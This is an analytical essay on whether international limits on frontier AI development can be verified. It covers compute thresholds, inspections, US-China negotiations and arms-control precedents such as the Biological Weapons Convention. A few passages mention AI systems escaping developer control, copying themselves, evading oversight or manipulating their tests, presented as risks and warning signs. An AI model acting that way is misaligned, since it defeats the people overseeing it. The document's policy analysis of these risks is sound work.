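The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligence is likely to be catastrophic if developers build it on the present course, has drafted a complete agreement. The agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing AI.

The draft would forbid any training run above 10^24 operations, less than a hundredth the size of the largest runs of 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and further training of models that predate the agreement could not exceed 10^23. Other proposals are much more permissive. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which ban training runs above a threshold, with thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

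Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared site. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could therefore train small models, but a forbidden run would be impractically slow.

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and each member would have a veto. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would keep the chip registers, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the rules. In an emergency, its director-general could change the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Both governments would also verify compliance themselves and receive everything the technical body learned.

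States would have 120 days to find their large chip clusters, move them to declared sites and submit a register, which they would update at least every 90 days. They would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The technical body could monitor the sites with resident inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and recomputation, which means repeating a sample of the declared work. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve each monitored training run in writing. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA already operates more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, so monitoring on this scale has a precedent.

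If the technical body couldn't tell what some chips were doing, their owner would have to switch them off. This is probably the draft's strongest provision, because inspectors can confirm that a data centre is idle without any of the unfinished technology. Switching chips off would be expensive for the owners, giving them a reason to help develop better checks.

The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections of suspected secret sites a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. The council has to approve each one by consensus, though, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, but the accuser would have to act on suspicion alone. The IAEA also depends on states' consent, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) expects an AI equivalent to face the same constraint.

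The draft also bans some research, because better algorithms could produce dangerous models below the compute limits. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough that states could monitor a good share of them. They admit that a handful of people working on ordinary computers might go unnoticed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to check such bans and acknowledges that publishing these methods could help evaders.

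Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty lacks political will, and that compliance will become harder to verify the longer governments wait. In August 2025 they judged that it was not obvious existing models could do much to advance superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Once models can do a large part of AI research, inspectors also have to monitor how people use them, which is more intrusive and may be infeasible. Amodei's account of AI speeding up its own development since the summer of 2026 suggests that this is already happening.

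### Building and testing the equipment

Most of the equipment still has to be built. Baker and colleagues list network taps, sensors, tamper-proof enclosures for servers and small computing clusters that both sides can guard. They also want software that can tell from a cluster's traffic whether it ran only the declared job. Harack and colleagues ask whether inspectors could verify a data centre housed in containers and still let its owner move it to a secret location, a question that matters to armies. Baker and colleagues look to government AI institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, the American military research agency, for funding. They also want companies and intelligence agencies to try to break the resulting equipment and software.

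Some of this work has begun. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers where a government-funded team attacks the verification equipment, controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all traffic between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, but does not cover undeclared computers. These experiments are useful, but a frontier training run uses far more chips, and a state would have far more resources than a test team for attacking the equipment.

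Tests in America will not be enough to convince Beijing, whose engineers would want to examine the devices themselves. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss joint research in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers that the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November. They also discuss how to turn broad aims into concrete, checkable claims, and set out three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Judging by their names, these seem to rely respectively on human inspection and audit, cryptographic proof, and checks built into chips and data centres.

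Lawfare explains that cryptographic proof could let a state run an agreed program on its secret data and show its rival only a verifiable result. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in China also supports the idea, arguing in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that systems can keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and that cryptography can prove such facts to outsiders.

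Shih and colleagues say that the methods vary in maturity, and that arrangements acceptable to both countries will need more research, testing and contact with officials and industry. IFP, an American policy institute, recommends that Washington use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures jointly, and that countries with national AI institutes develop the technical capacity together.

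## The view that verification of AI would fail or defeat itself

Joint research may produce better equipment, but sceptics doubt that equipment is the main obstacle. An inspector who sees enough to detect cheating usually also sees things unrelated to compliance, and a government may fear that exposure more than it values the agreement. Coe and Vaynman developed this argument for weapons in general in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), and later writers have applied it to AI.

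Armed forces cost the world $2.7 trillion in 2016. Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals spend so much when they could often reach the same balance of power by agreeing to arm less. They think too little is explained by the usual answer, that each side fears the other would cheat in secret, because a state that wanted an agreement could ease that fear by letting its rival inspect its forces.

### Why no level of access may suit both sides

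Coe and Vaynman's formal model has two states, one that could secretly build weapons and one that watches it. The watching state can offer concessions in return for restraint, or it can respond with war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to arm in secret. Each round of secret arming may succeed, but the watching state may detect the attempt first, and inspections make detection more likely. The main results are the same in an extension where both states can arm.

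The condition for compliance again sets the expected loss from cheating against the expected gain. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, it is:

[λ + t(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and t is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates by sparing both sides the costs of arming or conflict, and it is the most the watching state can offer as a reward. G is what the cheating state would gain from the new weapons, and k is what they cost. With invented values of 0.1 for λ, 10 for S, 60 for G and 1 for k, the watching state must detect at least 44% of attempts. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. It rises if the weapon can be built faster or would shift the balance of power further.

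There is also a limit to how thorough inspections can be. Inspectors learn where the inspected state's bases are and how good its other weapons are, which improves the watching state's prospects in a war or an arms race. Past some point, the watching state would do better to break the deal and use what it has learned. In the example, if the inspected state is safe only with inspections that catch up to 30% of attempts, the 44% minimum rules out a deal, though both states would be better off with one. If it is safe with inspections that catch up to 60%, any detection rate between 44% and 60% will work.

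In this model, the two states could always make a deal if inspections leaked nothing useful, however tempting it was to cheat. Under perfect monitoring, the watching state would learn of cheating immediately and be no worse off than without a deal. When a deal is impossible, it is because the watching state can't credibly promise to ignore the other secrets it learns.

### The historical cases

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The sites it guarded most closely included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the agency that concealed weapons work and protected him. The United States was backing attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the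 regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off. That is probably too strong, since a government that wanted Saddam gone might have invaded anyway. The recordings do support the narrower claim that he resisted inspections because he feared for his own security.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, so spies and newspapers could monitor compliance. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military work, and only inspectors inside them could detect the switch. The Allies had already inspected Germany quite successfully, but Britain refused inspections at home because they would have revealed how few weapons it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty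 called "the bareness of the cupboard".

The trade-off eased during the Cold War. An American-Soviet attempt to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded a few years later because satellites could by then count missile silos. Mobile intermediate-range missiles were harder to see from space. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place, then realised it could not accept such inspections itself. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty instead gave inspectors narrower access. At a production plant, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also come to suspect that their military was resisting inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence.

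The arms races in these periods account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, though the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending. Coe and Vaynman picked the cases for their variety, so the cases can show that the trade-off is sometimes decisive but are weaker evidence of how often it is.

### What an inspector in a data centre would learn

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse for capabilities that are small, quick to produce or similar to civilian ones, and for sites that hold other secrets. AI data centres are large, like battleships, but they are also dual-use, like aircraft factories, since the same chips can serve commercial customers and an intelligence agency.

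*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) lists what a monitor might need to see to confirm that a training run stayed under a limit: the number of chips, how they are connected, how busy they are, the traffic between them and the training work itself. The first three would also reveal how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power and where it would run short. The training work could expose a company's algorithms. An inspector would probably also notice weak points in a site's security, which a rival could use to steal a model's weights.

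Learning a rival's training method is worse than learning where its missiles are because it directly improves the capability that the agreement is supposed to limit, and nobody can take the knowledge back if the agreement collapses. The secret may also be a weakness, as in Britain's case. Chinese companies might not want American officials to find out how well their domestic chips work, since the officials could then judge whether US export controls are succeeding.

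Military work makes access even harder. Yao Xu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai point out in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026) that the US Department of Defense agreed with eight technology companies in May 2026 to put their AI on its classified networks. They argue that companies could announce a slowdown while continuing internally, and that models would go through several generations while governments negotiated. They also doubt that a pause could cover thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups. This objection is weaker against a pause limited to frontier training, which few organisations can afford.

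Rules about how armies use AI are also hard to verify, because measuring a server doesn't show what the model running on it will do. Missiles were easier to inspect. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* recalls that the Soviet Union had two missiles with an identical first stage, only one of which the INF Treaty banned. Inspectors could tell them apart by physical measurement.

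### Daley's three warnings

Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, tests the idea on an agreement that would require less than restraint. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute on covered chips, and could go ahead with it only if it was monitored. National laws would make AI companies and cloud providers keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly run secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories and request access if something looked wrong. The two governments would agree beforehand what counted as a serious breach and what would follow. Each would get warning of the other's progress without having to slow its own.

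Daley's first warning, which he takes from Coe and Vaynman, is that the evidence of compliance is often in the same place as the secrets. He adds a comparison by the political scientists Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A missile silo is large, fixed and used for little else, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places AI computing between the two.

The second warning is that better monitoring software, which can spot a forbidden run, can also extract secrets from harmless-looking records. This weakens optimists' hope that remote sensors and automated analysis will let states check more while intruding less. A rival might learn how often a laboratory runs experiments from a series of reports on chip use, or how reliable a country's computing is from a record of outages. A government also has to consider what a rival's future AI systems could infer from the data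 it hands over today.

Daley takes the third from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Instruments have measurable error rates, but politicians decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, as the failed bargaining over test-ban inspections in 1963 showed. Opponents of a test ban stressed that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but its usefulness for cheating depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents chose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest. Daley expects similar disputes over how large a hidden training run inspectors must be able to detect, with some objections exposing real defects and others intended to block the agreement.

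Together, these problems mean that improving one part of verification can worsen another. Suppose engineers build a better system for analysing data-centre records. The inspected state worries about what else the system might reveal, so it hands over fewer records. The remaining doubt gives opponents of a deal in the other state a reason to demand stronger proof. That requires more intrusive access, which increases the fear of spying and can leave the two governments further from agreement.

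Daley argues this from history and logic and doesn't measure the size of the effects. Such a cycle can end in agreement if each new demand for access is smaller than the last, and in the INF talks the United States reduced its own demands. Daley's argument still makes it risky to assume that each technical advance brings an agreement closer.

### When the leader wants no warning

Daley also says that "verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists". He assumes that the two governments want an agreement and asks only whether they could monitor it. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, likewise asks why adversaries negotiate at all before asking how to enforce what they sign.

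Mutual warning appeals to both sides when they expect development to continue, think a small lead will not last, and would rather give up secrecy than risk a costly emergency effort to catch up. A state that expects its lead to bring lasting dominance would have no reason to join, though its rival would welcome the arrangement. Warnings would let the rival know when to speed up, steal the new model or threaten retaliation, and would give the leader little in return. Some nuclear agreements rested on each side accepting that it could not escape the other's weapons, and Daley notes that an AI race may offer no such basis.

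This objection applies less to a leader that wants to use part of its lead to improve safety, as Amodei proposes, because declared training runs would help it judge how large the lead is. So the same agreement could attract a cautious leader and repel one that wanted to dominate, and a rival would struggle to tell which kind of leader it faced.

### Distrust between Washington and Beijing

In 2024 a large American delegation went to Switzerland to discuss AI risks with Chinese officials. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese side dismissed the concern about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, says Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

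In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing writes that Western governments tend to think rules and transparency can gradually build trust, while Chinese diplomacy more often treats trust as a precondition for cooperation. Someone who holds the Chinese view Xiao describes could regard intrusive inspections between states that distrust each other as more dangerous than having no agreement.

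The Chinese government has already treated chips that report their own location, one proposed form of verification, as a possible threat. DigiconAsia relays reports that Chinese authorities summoned Nvidia executives and questioned them about their chips' "tracking and positioning" capabilities and whether the chips could be shut down remotely. In January 2026 the United States required some chips bound for China to pass through American territory for testing. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance says this requirement heightened Chinese concern about tampering and back doors.

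Chinese authors also suspect that talk of safety serves containment. Cai Cuihong, deputy director of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, told a Chinese news site that three successive American administrations had all assumed that China is their most important competitor in AI. Yao and colleagues warn that a pause proposed by companies could become a tool of competition between states. They cite a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic sent six engineers to America's National Security Agency to help it use a model and design offensive cyber operations. The report came out the day after Anthropic called for a coordinated pause.

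Among American critics, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that Beijing's AI diplomacy spreads its own standards and political preferences, though they allow that it may be more performance than substance. They still want Washington to help shape international rules. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject arms control for AI outright. The Center for American Progress, which favours exploring an agreement, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in September, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

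The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks but opposes signing anything. It warns that one party may formally leave a treaty and build freely while the others remain bound, or stay in and cheat. Its example of the first danger is the Washington Naval Treaty, one of the warship agreements that Coe and Vaynman count as a partial success. Both readings are fair, since the limits held down competition in large warships for more than a decade without needing inspectors, but the agreements later broke down. The breakdown followed political changes in Germany and Japan, which better verification would not have prevented.

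### How earlier negotiators got round the trade-off

The United States and the Soviet Union also distrusted each other, but they still agreed to inspections. *Trust, but P(verify)*, a 2026 piece by nuclear policy specialists Panda and McKeon, accepts that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political. It concludes that experts should prepare the technical work now, even if an agreement looks unlikely, so that it is ready when politics changes. It also warns against planning around the worst case, which would make almost any remaining doubt disqualifying.

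Xiao is more hopeful about narrow cooperation than about strategic trust. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), she recommends starting with cooperation on misuse by criminals and terrorists, accident reporting and emergency contacts. She also suggests that governments avoid announcing new sanctions just before they meet. These steps would expose few secrets, but they would not slow either country's AI development.

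For agreements that do need inspections, Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that reports only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to believe that the third party was impartial and that the rival's spies had not infiltrated it, and Iraq's experience gives them reason to fear infiltration. Daley proposes a monitoring channel that separates proof of compliance from other information and lets the inspected state check what leaves the building. Engineers have several ideas for limiting access this way, but Daley says that whether they would work against a hostile state is conjecture. He also wants experts from both countries to test the methods together before negotiating positions harden. Such joint work took two decades for the nuclear test ban, which he considers far too slow for AI.

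Monitoring may not need to be complete. Coe and Vaynman point out that the nuclear deal with Iran covered reactors and centrifuge plants closely but left out military bases, where inspectors might have identified targets for an attack. They argue that fuller access could have made the deal unacceptable to Iran. An AI agreement could similarly begin with commercial data centres and leave out military ones. But this gap would matter more than it did in Iran's case, because a military data centre could carry out an entire forbidden training run.

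Negotiators could also choose a broader rule that is easier to check. Coe and Vaynman observe in a footnote that the interwar powers could have avoided having to tell military vehicles from civilian ones by banning all mechanised vehicles. The cost to the civilian economy would have been enormous. Shutting down all large data centres would likewise expose fewer secrets than permitting some kinds of AI training and forbidding others, but governments would also have to give up the data centres' commercial and medical uses.

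## The view that restraint need not wait for verification

A government might test its own AI models thoroughly, or keep them away from its nuclear weapons, even if it knew its rival did neither. Such restraint needs no inspectors, so it avoids disputes over their access. People who want to start with it disagree about how far it can go. Some rely on each side's concern for its own safety. Others would add exchanges of technical information, and the most ambitious want governments to agree in advance on when they would slow down.

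### Restraint for one's own sake

Developers and governments have reason to want AI systems that follow instructions, even if they know nothing about their rivals. A system that escapes its developer's control usually does so first on the developer's own computers, where it can reach the company's code, accounts and customers. A government runs a similar risk when it connects an unreliable system to its armed forces or power grid.

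A reckless rival still reduces the value of caution. Suppose a developer would lose 15 units by doing extra testing and 1,000 units in a worldwide catastrophe, and the testing lowers the chance that its system causes one by two percentage points. The testing is worth 20 units, so the developer should do it. If a rival has a 10% chance of causing the same catastrophe anyway, the testing is worth only 18, because it makes no difference when the rival causes the catastrophe. If the rival's chance is 50%, the testing is worth 10, less than the developer would lose by doing it, so the developer should skip it. The developer also loses more by testing if the delay lets the rival take customers or a military lead.

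Self-interested restraint makes sense whatever a rival does when precautions require little sacrifice, and when accidents mostly hurt whoever causes them. The case is weaker when restraint requires a large sacrifice and everyone shares the danger. A company also has too little reason to be careful, since it can't lose more than it owns, however much damage it does to others. A government has more at stake and can impose rules on its own companies.

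Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls the national version of this approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks from its own systems because its security requires it, and any binding agreement would be a bonus. China has already done some of this. Over the past four years its regulators have made companies register and test models, at first to protect the state's control over information and later to deal with products such as companion chatbots and AI agents. Sheehan thinks they did this without dramatically slowing innovation. The example is therefore encouraging evidence that countries will adopt safeguards on their own, but weak evidence that they would give up capability in their own interest.

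Sam Altman made a similar argument for companies in September, when he scaled back OpenAI's development. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes him as saying, "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." But he mentioned only American pressure, and AI executives name Chinese competition as a main reason for moving fast. Self-interest can probably justify testing, better security and delays of a few weeks, like the one Anthropic has announced, but a halt of several years would be much harder to justify by self-interest alone.

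### Exchanges and warnings

Governments could also help each other to be careful. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings Institution, July 2026), MacCarthy and Schonander propose that American and Chinese technical experts meet regularly and share what they know, without either side owing the other anything in return. The experts would discuss a short list of dangers, such as models that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and models whose mistakes could damage critical infrastructure. They would compare how they test for these dangers before releasing a model and how they keep models contained. They might also promise to contact each other between meetings if something urgent happened.

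MacCarthy and Schonander would leave out export controls, Chinese access to American models, and any pressure on China to give up open-source models. They would postpone red lines and limits on releases until the two sides had built some confidence.

This kind of exchange needs little verification because the recipient can try out what it receives. If Chinese researchers describe a test for whether a model evades its operators' control, American researchers can run it on their own models and see whether it works. A useless test would waste some of their time. But if the Chinese researchers say that every Chinese company uses the test, the Americans have no similar way to check this.

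Some exchanges could do harm, since knowing how to test for a dangerous ability can help someone build it. Sheehan would accept even an adversary having a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) suggests discussing how to organise "red teams", groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. He would not share the prompts that get models to disclose sensitive data, or specialist biological knowledge that developers feed into them.

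The second benefit Sheehan expects is that conversations between officials might correct some exaggerated fears. Officials who know nothing about a rival's safeguards tend to assume the worst. American officials can't take a Chinese colleague's word that his government tests for some danger, but in a long conversation they can often tell whether he has thought seriously about it. This is evidence of competence but only weak evidence of compliance, since a government can employ knowledgeable officials and still cheat.

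The 2024 talks in Switzerland turned to export controls partly because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Singer thinks the prospects have improved because China now invests more in safety. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's.

MacCarthy and Schonander's model is the agreement later in 2024 between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In their account, the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Each had its own reasons for the policy and did not make it conditional on the other's. Neither leader gave up anything he wanted, which limits what the precedent can show. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the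 new talks to aim for agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's. MacCarthy and Schonander think the talks cannot deliver that much. Sheehan, who shares their modest aims, admits that these might prove insufficient.

### Agreed brakes without trust

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, argues that the two countries need to agree only about catastrophe. Neither gains from AI that copies itself without permission, evades oversight or makes mass killing easier. She would have them agree on early warning signs, and on which development steps would slow or pause once those signs showed that danger was outpacing safeguards. The slowdown has to take effect before a model acquires the dangerous ability, because afterwards may be too late.

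Wagman thinks this is more realistic than a permanent speed limit. Governments would only have to say now what would persuade them to accept a slowdown later. They could also agree on the warning signs without inspecting anything. The Center for American Progress similarly proposes that the two countries define now what kind of "genuine security threat" would require them to slow down.

A rival would still need to know when the signs had appeared. The table lists Wagman's examples, with a rough assessment of how much of each an outsider could see.

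| Warning sign | What a rival could see without access |
|---|---|
| AI does much more of the research on AI by itself | Very little, since the evidence is in internal records |
| Models get better at manipulating the tests they take | Only what released models do |
| Models move sharply towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities | Only what released models can do |
| Use of compute grows unusually fast | A fair amount, from chip sales, power use and satellite images |
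| Developers see less of what increasingly independent systems are doing | Very little |

For most of these signs, the developer that would have to brake also holds the evidence, so it would be tempted to report a slightly lower number or test a little less often. Once a brake was due, the rival would have to check that the specified work had stopped, as with any pause.

Wagman openly accepts that neither country has good reason to hold back unless it is fairly confident that its rival is bound too, so she thinks the aim should be to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly". Supporters of verification set themselves almost the same standard. She also points out that the embedded evaluators Amodei proposes would not settle whether a rival state is bound.

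Wagman chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Its members don't have to trust one another, but experts from other countries examine each member's laws and how well they work, and the organisation publishes lists of countries that fall short. Wagman's pact likewise wouldn't require trust but would still need a good deal of verification. It differs from other proposals mainly in timing, since governments could agree on the warning signs first and build the means of checking before they had to slow development. That helps only if the signs don't appear before the checks are ready, and by Amodei's account the first sign in the table already has.

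### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up a dialogue on AI between their governments, but it gave no agenda. According to the newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the dialogue promised to end a two-year freeze in official talks on AI risks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, which would restrain criminals and terrorists more than either government. Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations compared the two governments' accounts of the whole summit and found that both claimed stability but meant different things by it.

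The dialogue became more concrete when Xi visited Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical. Each announces a dialogue to "exchange views" on risks and benefits, a further round in November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The American text calls the subject "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said that the two sides had agreed to use this term, but the Chinese text uses "AI".

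Neither text commits anyone to slow down or accept verification. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report.

Both governments could at least draw on existing domestic rules. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* points out that California makes companies report critical safety incidents, that New York sets a deadline of about 72 hours, and that China also requires rapid reports of serious incidents. A government that receives such reports could pass some of them on to its rival, though the rival could not know how many it had withheld.

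On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended something similar. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") (Yang and Wang, 2026), Xi calls for better coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, and Trump calls for cooperation on farm products, energy and superintelligence. The account does not mention a separate session of the AI dialogue or any results from one. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' approaches and reports Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

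The year's most specific understanding is known only from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing it in several ways: humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and nobody should launch a major operation without human involvement. These are different rules, and under the narrowest, a drone could still choose its own target within an operation that a human had launched.

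The Chinese account does not mention military decisions. Xi's phrase about human control is broad enough to include them, but it doesn't confirm what Bessent described. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. An inspector would have trouble verifying compliance in any case, because an officer who approves every recommendation within seconds also counts as "involved".

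The two governments have shown that they can talk about AI risks and make modest promises without verification. Nothing they have published suggests that either has slowed its AI development as a result. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, Washington took further steps to restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competing with each other, which makes it very difficult for them to "take aggressive action together".

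### How Chinese experts read the talks

Chinese commentators mostly welcomed the talks and wanted more detail from them. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants to build on the 2024 nuclear statement by including Britain, France and Russia and developing operational rules for assessing and controlling the risks. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so the countries would have to agree on which uses are unacceptable. His colleague Xiao Qian worries that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. A channel for reporting incidents could help even if neither side believed everything the other said, because a government whose system malfunctioned would want its rival to know it was an accident.

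Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants China and the United States to exchange incident reports and testing methods as equals. She says China would not accept compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". This leaves room for checks that both countries design together, but it probably rules out the quickest route, which is for China to adopt procedures already worked out by American companies and evaluators.

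The most demanding reading came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. In an article republished in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US and China discuss in their November AI dialogue?"), it argues that incident reporting can't rest on verbal promises and that the two sides should agree on which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail, and what should happen if one of them fails to report. Those terms would make reporting obligatory, but a penalty for failing to report is useful only if the other side can discover the incident some other way, and the article doesn't explain how it could.

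Gilad Abiri observes in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?", 2026) that incident reports help only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Such a rule could prevent harm, but each government would then want to know whether the other was enforcing it.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

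The main historical warning against relying on promises concerns biological weapons. The case began in November 1969, when President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without asking the Soviet Union to do the same. This restraint was self-interested, because the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and officials feared that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

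The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, made the ban international. It forbids states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can consult that country or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's leading sponsors. By 1974 it had set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that made drugs and vaccines and concealed a weapons programme. By some estimates, Biopreparat employed 30,000 or more people in the 1980s, and the whole programme employed about 60,000. Its scientists prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. The programme continued for about 17 years after the convention took effect, until President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992 and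 ordered it to stop.

An accident had nearly exposed the Soviet biological weapons program much earlier. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When American diplomats asked for an explanation, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible for years. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues could not investigate in the city until 1992, when they found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the site. Incident channels are meant for events like this one, and the Soviet government lied when asked about it.

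The scale of the programme became known mainly through defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, its deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. Alibek later said he had believed that the Americans were secretly continuing their own programme until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991 and saw that they had stopped. If so, the lack of inspections both hid Soviet cheating and helped the people who ran the programme justify it to themselves, though a project of that size would have had other defenders.

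The convention can also be read more favourably. More than 180 states have joined, and investigators have established only a few serious violations, such as a South African programme in the 1980s that was much smaller than the Soviet one. The United States did not restart its own biological weapons work, even after it learned what the Soviet Union had done. No government now openly claims a right to biological weapons. Soviet leaders had to keep theirs secret, which made the weapons less useful for threatening anyone.

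The effect of the Biological Weapons Convention is uncertain. Most of its members never wanted biological weapons, so their compliance doesn't show that the ban restrained them. Because nobody inspects, some violations may never have come to light. The United States still accuses Russia of keeping an offensive programme.

The ban was reasonable for Washington mainly because Soviet cheating did not leave the United States defenceless. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons is similar, since a state that breaks it endangers itself as well as its rival. Promising to stop training more capable AI without verification is much riskier if, as Amodei fears, the side that cheats could gain a decisive lead.

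Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention. They negotiated from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss cheating and might expose American defensive research and company secrets. The convention still has no inspectors, and no state has withdrawn from it.

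## Whether ignorance of a rival drives a race

If mistaken beliefs like Ken Alibek's about the American biological weapons programme keep rivals racing, evidence of restraint could stop them. But a rival that sees the evidence might race anyway because it would rather be ahead than level. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, these are two separate games, and verification serves a different purpose in each.

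In both games, two parties decide at the same time whether to hold back or race. The table gives invented scores for how much one party values each result. The other party has the same preferences.

| Result | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 3 |
| This party races and its rival holds back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
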